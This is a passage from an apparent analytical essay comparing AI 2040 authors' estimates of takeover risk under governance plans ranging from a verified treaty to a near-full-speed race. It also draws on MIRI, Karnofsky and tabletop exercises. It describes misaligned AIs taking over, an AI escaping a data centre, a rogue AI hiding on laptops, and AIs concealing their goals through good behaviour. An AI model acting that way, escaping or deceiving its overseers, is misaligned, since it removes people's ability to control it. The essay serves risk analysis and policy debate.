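| B: sabotage of the rival | 8–15% | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
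| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company slows down | 10–20% | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D: near-full-speed race | 25–50% | 1 year | 25% | 10% |

The first column of percentages gives the range across five of the six authors (Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Greenblatt and Romeo Dean). The other columns give Lifland's medians for better and worse ways of carrying out each plan. They assume somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. Plan S, the indefinite halt, has no row because the authors count it under "other". Plan D requires AI projects to spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and Lifland calls anything below that Plan E.

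All five think Plan D is the most likely path. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30% each, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. Four of them think the world will probably not follow Plan D, and they disagree about what it will do instead.

The chance of a great future is lower than the chance of avoiding a takeover because people can misuse AI that does what it is told. The authors fear that a race would tempt a chief executive or president to become a dictator, or frighten other countries into war. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, dividing the first chance by the second gives the chance of a great future once a takeover has been avoided. This is 58% under Plan A, 56% under C+, 50% under B and C, and 40% under D. Domestic regulation comes close to a verified deal on this measure, perhaps because a law that binds several companies leaves none of them alone in the lead.

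Extra time explains only part of the differences between the plans. Going from Plan D to Plan C lengthens takeoff by about five weeks and raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Going from C to C+ adds about five months but only 5 points. Five extra weeks of research can hardly help three times as much as five extra months. The larger gain probably comes partly from the kind of company that is willing to slow down, which probably also spends well over 1% on safety and listens to its safety staff.

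The returns on safety resources also diminish steeply. Lifland estimates that safety work would get 500,000 H100-equivalents for a year under Plan D and 100 billion under Plan A. Researchers would put in 200 person-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A. Plan A therefore has 200,000 times as much safety compute and 5,000 times as much human labour, but the odds of avoiding a takeover are only about eight times better, rising from 1 to 3 under Plan D to about 2.6 to 1 under Plan A.

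The same column gives a rough idea of how much safety depends on an agreement. Suppose that a plan with better odds always succeeds where a plan with worse odds would have succeeded. The cases then divide up like this:

| What it takes to avoid a takeover | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Even a near-full-speed race is safe | 25% |
| A leading company has to slow down | 15% |
| A government has to regulate its companies | 5% |
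| The leader has to sabotage its rival and use the time | 5% |
| Rival states have to make a verified deal | 22% |
| None of these plans is enough | 28% |

On this reading, the choice of plan matters in 47% of cases, and paths without an agreement are enough in slightly more than half of those. The assumption behind it is too simple for Plan B, since sabotage could start a war in a case where regulation would have worked. If Plan B is excluded, domestic measures are enough in 20% of all cases.

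### An average over the paths without an agreement

Together, the two kinds of probability imply about a 35% chance of avoiding a takeover if rival states never make a deal. The midpoints of the likelihood ranges are 11.5% for Plan B, 16.5% for C+, 15% for C and 37.5% for D, which add up to 80.5%. Multiplying each by Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover under that plan gives 5.75, 7.4, 6 and 9.4 points. These total about 28.5, which is about 35% of 80.5. The same method gives a 17% chance of a great future.

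This is only an illustration, because the likelihoods come from five people and the outcomes from one. If Plan D gets the top of its likelihood range and the others get the bottom of theirs, the result is 32%. If Plan D gets the bottom and the others get the top, it is 39%. So the five people's disagreement about which path the world will take has little effect on the result.

The overall chance of avoiding a takeover depends heavily on whose estimates are used. Hamamoto gives several authors' own estimates for Plans C and D. Kokotajlo puts the chance at about 30% under C and 10% under D, while Greenblatt puts it at about 80% and 55%. Weighting just these two plans by the same midpoints gives 16% for Kokotajlo, 29% for Lifland's table and 62% for Greenblatt. The individual estimates use looser assumptions than the table, so the comparison isn't exact, but different definitions are unlikely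 to explain most of the gap.

By these estimates, more than four fifths of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plans A to D comes from futures without a deal. Multiplying Plan A's midpoint of 9% by its 72% chance of avoiding a takeover gives 6.5%, compared with 28.5% for the four other plans together. The gap arises because the authors think a deal is so unlikely, not because the other paths are safe. Plan D alone contributes more than Plan A, even though three quarters of its futures end in a takeover.

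Lifland's figures can be used to compare campaigning for a treaty with campaigning for domestic regulation. On those figures, moving 10 percentage points of likelihood from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 4.7 points, while moving them from Plan D to Plan C+ raises it by 2. Campaigning for domestic regulation is therefore the better choice if a campaigner can raise its likelihood at least 2.4 times as easily as that of a treaty. The required ratio is lower if regulation also makes a treaty more likely. Kokotajlo now expects it to, and argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that China would take talks more seriously if the United States had already accepted costs at home.

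### Why estimates for Plan C run from 20% to 70%

AI 2040 has six authors, who worked on the project for about a year and still disagree sharply about what happens if a leading company slows down alone. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover in that case at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. Larsen and Greenblatt wrote the alignment roadmap for this situation together, so they have much the same plan in mind and disagree about whether it would work.

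The authors disagree mostly about what a company can achieve in a few months. Their estimates of takeover risk range from 19% to 30% under Plan A, where takeoff lasts about six years. That is a spread of 11 points, compared with 50 under Plan C and 45 under Plan D.

Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers working alone might not solve alignment even in a decade, but that a billion honest AI researchers, about as capable as people and thinking 100 times as fast, could plausibly solve it in a few years. A leading company would have to build those researchers, confirm that they were honest and wait for their results before its competitors caught up. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap has a more modest aim, since the first AIs only need to be trustworthy and wise enough to build slightly better successors. People who think that is sufficient will consider a lead of a few months much more useful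 than people who think the whole problem has to be solved first.

A simple model shows how large a difference of opinion it takes to produce these numbers. Suppose each author has a best guess for how long the safety work would take with AI's help. Suppose also that each thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies within a factor of four of that guess, in either direction (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). A takeover follows if the work takes longer than the time available. The risk is then:

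| Time available | Best guess of 2 months | Best guess of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| **1 month** | 69% | 96% |
| **6 months** | 21% | 69% |
| **9 months** | 14% | 58% |
| **6 years** | Under 1% | 10% |

If six months are available for the research, a best guess that it will take two months gives roughly Greenblatt's risk, and a best guess of a year gives roughly Larsen's and Kokotajlo's. None of them has published such a guess, and nobody has data that would settle the question. But a sixfold disagreement about how long an unprecedented research project will take is quite ordinary.

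The length of the slowdown matters as much as the difficulty of the work. Plan C covers any slowdown of a month or more, so two authors who agree about alignment could still report very different risks if one imagines a one-month pause and the other imagines nine months. This may be why Lifland's table implies a 60% risk under Plan C while his own estimate is about 50%.

The bottom row of the model is lower than the authors' real estimates for Plan A, so they must think that much of the remaining risk has causes that more time doesn't remove. Kokotajlo says the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe is safe, and he ranks a breakdown of the deal second. A leading company that slows down alone doesn't depend on a deal, but it can make the same mistake about its own AI, and it has less time to notice.

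### Greenblatt's earlier estimates

Greenblatt published his own estimates in October 2025 for the earlier list of plans, which are lettered similarly to AI 2040's. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A, in which strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75% under his Plan E, in which hardly anybody makes an effort. He thought the main task under Plan E would be to increase political will.

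Together with Greenblatt's 2026 figures, these make a rough scale of risk: 7% with a strong agreement, about 20% when a leading company slows down, 45% in a race with some safety work, and 75% with almost none. The definitions changed slightly between the two years, so only the large differences mean much. A leading company that slows down lowers the risk from 45% to 20%, about twice the further drop from 20% to 7% that an agreement would add. On Greenblatt's view, then, a careful leader gets most of the benefit of a treaty. Larsen would disagree and attribute most of the safety to the agreement, because his risk estimate falls from about 70% under Plan C to 30% or less under Plan A.

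Lifland gives a 75% risk for Plan D, in which companies make a modest effort on safety. Greenblatt gives the same risk for no effort at all. Greenblatt's 7% for Plan A is well below the 19 to 30% that AI 2040 gave for its own Plan A a year later. He may have become more pessimistic, or his 2025 estimate may have assumed that governments carry out the plan well, whereas Lifland's medians include clumsy versions.

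### Verdicts without numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, is more pessimistic than most of these authors. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the one MIRI favours, countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI, and then halt frontier development together. In the others, the United States races ahead with a national project and tries to control AI worldwide, governments regulate as lightly as they do now, or countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers the risk unacceptable in all three.

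MIRI's verdict of "unacceptable" is a judgement about how much risk people should tolerate, and someone could reach it using Lifland's numbers. In his table, the best path without an agreement has a 50% chance of ending in a takeover. Besides takeover, MIRI counts the dangers of misuse by malicious people, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. If there were four independent dangers, each with a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all four catastrophes would be only 52%. MIRI's verdict is therefore easier to compare with Lifland's chances of a great future, which are at most 25% without an agreement, than with his chances of takeover.

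MIRI and the AI Futures Project differ more over Plan A than over the paths without a deal. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts it would work as written. Soares expects people who study alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nothing like present methods can produce a safe superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to listen to this answer. He hopes attempting Plan A might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt.

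If Soares is right, the late pause in Plan C is less likely to work than Plan A. It depends on the same kind of AI-assisted research, but staff would have only months to discover that their conclusions were wrong, and pressure from a close competitor would discourage them from checking. His argument applies less to an early domestic pause, which doesn't require anyone to finish the research before development resumes, though one country can't sustain a pause alone indefinitely.

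Holden Karnofsky, who later became the main advocate of Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy, took a more hopeful view in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He thinks the world has a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research field on this danger stops growing and produces no surprising insights. He prefers the word "playbook" to "plan" because a start-up needs a plan to avoid failing by default, and he doesn't think failure is the default with AI. He recommends four kinds of work that can each improve the odds: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security.

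On Karnofsky's list, only standards and monitoring might need an agreement between states, and both can begin within one country. The list resembles the paths in which a developer puts resources into safety, protects its models and sets an example. He admits that the idea of a successful but careful AI project is highly controversial, and that many people who worry about AI think such projects do more harm than good.

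Karnofsky's optimism is hard to compare with the others' pessimism because he gives no figure, and Kokotajlo's 10% chance of avoiding a takeover in a race is arguably nontrivial too. The practical difference is that Karnofsky expects many small improvements to add up, while Kokotajlo thinks they won't gain enough time. Lifland's 15 points for moving from Plan D to Plan C somewhat support Karnofsky's view, because that move needs only one willing company and a few weeks.

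### Scenario sets that don't give odds

Some writers deliberately avoid giving probabilities. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) developed the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios in *Advanced AI* by consulting experts, identifying the most important factors and using morphological analysis, which involves listing the values each factor could take and looking for combinations that make sense together. The UK's Government Office for Science took a similar approach in its five scenarios for AI in 2030.

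Both sets include a future in which safety doesn't depend on cooperation. In the Centre's set, AI's abilities may reach a plateau, and one of the British scenarios is called "AI Disappoints". Rival states don't need a treaty about superintelligence if nobody can build it. These futures show that AI might be less dangerous than people fear, but they aren't evidence that a lead over rivals, a domestic law or better defences would work against an AI that could take over.

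AI progress could plateau, but people have predicted this many times. Kokotajlo points out that critics have repeatedly named things AI would not be able to do, such as reasoning about causes or working independently, and that developers overcame each obstacle within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining obstacle is that AI needs far more examples than people do to learn a task. This may not prevent the automation of AI research, because companies can record thousands of employees and run hundreds of thousands of AI agents to generate the examples.

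These scenario sets also don't show that safety without cooperation is impossible when AI is powerful. If analysts choose five factors with three possible values each, there are 243 combinations, and five scenarios can cover only a few of them. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which safety comes before any treaty, is more direct evidence that such a path is conceivable, though thezvi compares it to a desperate last throw in American football.

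### Where the numbers come from

The probabilities in AI 2040 are personal judgements. Lifland doubts his own precise figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. AI 2040 adds that its recommendation doesn't depend on the details. The order of the rows is therefore a more reliable guide to which path to prefer than any particular percentage. How safe the world would be without an agreement is harder to judge, because that depends on the percentages.

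The scenario writers draw partly on about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most of the games begin a few months before AI research is fully automated and cover about a year. Players usually race. Countries outside the race notice the danger late, the public is angry but achieves little, and by the end the AIs could easily take over if they were misaligned. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they didn't expect to be able to align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

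In other games, leaders suddenly decided to shut everything down, often after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but they usually acted too late. In three or four games, countries had agreed to shut down most data centres, but at least one government was running a small secret project and a rogue AI was hiding on scattered laptops. These games ended before anyone found out what would happen next.

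The organisers also ran about ten games in which the United States and China had already agreed in principle on something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but about two still failed. In those, governments limited compute for several years without making research transparent and made little progress on alignment, and then a new administration removed the limits. In another game the AIs were loyal, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with his Chinese counterpart.

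These games are decent evidence about how informed people behave under pressure, and they support the authors' view that a race is the most likely path. They are no evidence about how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned. The games therefore can't test the takeover risks under Plans C and D, which are the figures that change the answer most. Players may also have read AI 2027 before playing, and some of the games were part of the research for it.

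### A shared outlook and a missing track record

All six authors believe that AI could automate AI research within a few years, that superintelligence could follow soon after, and that it could then take control. The range of their estimates therefore excludes the views of people who reject any of these premises. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that he found AI 2040 so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like himself who don't. The technologist Ramez Naam thinks a rapid software-driven takeoff is improbable because he expects steep diminishing returns. He would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and AI that might plausibly want to do harm.

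A sceptic can still use Lifland's table by treating its figures as conditional on AI of this kind arriving on roughly this schedule. Someone who gives that a 30% chance would multiply the 65% takeover risk without an agreement by 0.3 and get about 20%. That is still enormous, but the sacrifices each path requires would matter more, because in the other 70% of cases a company that gave up its lead or a government that held back its industry would have done so for nothing.

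In a comment that thezvi reproduces, Buterin writes that he would side with AI 2040's critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to AI 2040 if he expected superintelligence in 2030. Since he doesn't know, he favours defences that are worth building either way. He also suggests that the two camps agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. thezvi likes this in principle but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because companies and governments have already pressed ahead after several events that people used to call alarm bells.

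Some scenario writers have good records as forecasters. thezvi notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, and that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote years ago about 2026 looks remarkably like the real 2026. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. These forecasts were about technical progress, which can be checked after a year or two, and nobody has a similar record of forecasting AI takeovers. Only one of the paths will happen, and any outcome would be compatible with both a 20% and a 70% estimate.

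Kokotajlo is wary of political forecasts. He told 80,000 Hours that nearly everyone had expected jobs to dominate public concern about AI, yet many Americans also worry about an AI takeover or data centres' water use. He thinks people in Washington understand what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. The same caution applies to his own group's estimates of a 3 to 15% chance of a deal and an 8 to 25% chance of domestic regulation.

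Another weakness of the conditional estimates is that the path taken will depend partly on how safe AIs appear. Companies are more likely to race if their AIs appear well behaved, and governments are more likely to intervene after a frightening incident. If appearances are a fair guide, races will happen mostly where alignment is fairly easy, and regulation mostly where it is hard. Plan D would then go better, and Plan C+ worse, than if the path were chosen at random. If misaligned AIs hide their goals well, companies can learn little from their good behaviour, and this effect disappears.

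### Changes since July 2026

The authors are still revising AI 2040, and its list of changes includes corrections to the supplements as late as 23 September. The October range for Plan A is lower than the 5 to 20% in 80,000 Hours' July summary, perhaps because the definition is narrower or because the authors have become somewhat less optimistic. The July summary also gives Kokotajlo's estimate of total catastrophe under Plan A as roughly 15%, which is below the whole range of takeover risks the authors report for that plan. Either he doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe, or he gave slightly different estimates at different times.

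If the United States regulates first and then approaches China, as Kokotajlo now recommends, the path begins as Plan C+ and ends as Plan A, so it isn't obvious which row of the table it belongs in. Counting it under Plan A would make the table understate how useful domestic regulation is.

The assumption that each plan starts in early 2029 may also be out of date for some plans. Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research is late 2028. If that date is right, there is an even chance that the plans begin after the start of the period they were meant to slow down, and the figures for Plans C and C+ are probably too high. A government or company that acted in 2027 would avoid this problem.

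The October table predates two events from later in the autumn. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was longer than the month that Plan C requires, but it was partial and came before takeoff. The elections made new federal rules on AI more likely, but Plan C+ requires regulation that slows development by at least two months, which the FRONTIER Act isn't designed to do. Both events make a later slowdown a little more likely, but we can't tell from them whether the takeover risk would then be 20% or 70%.
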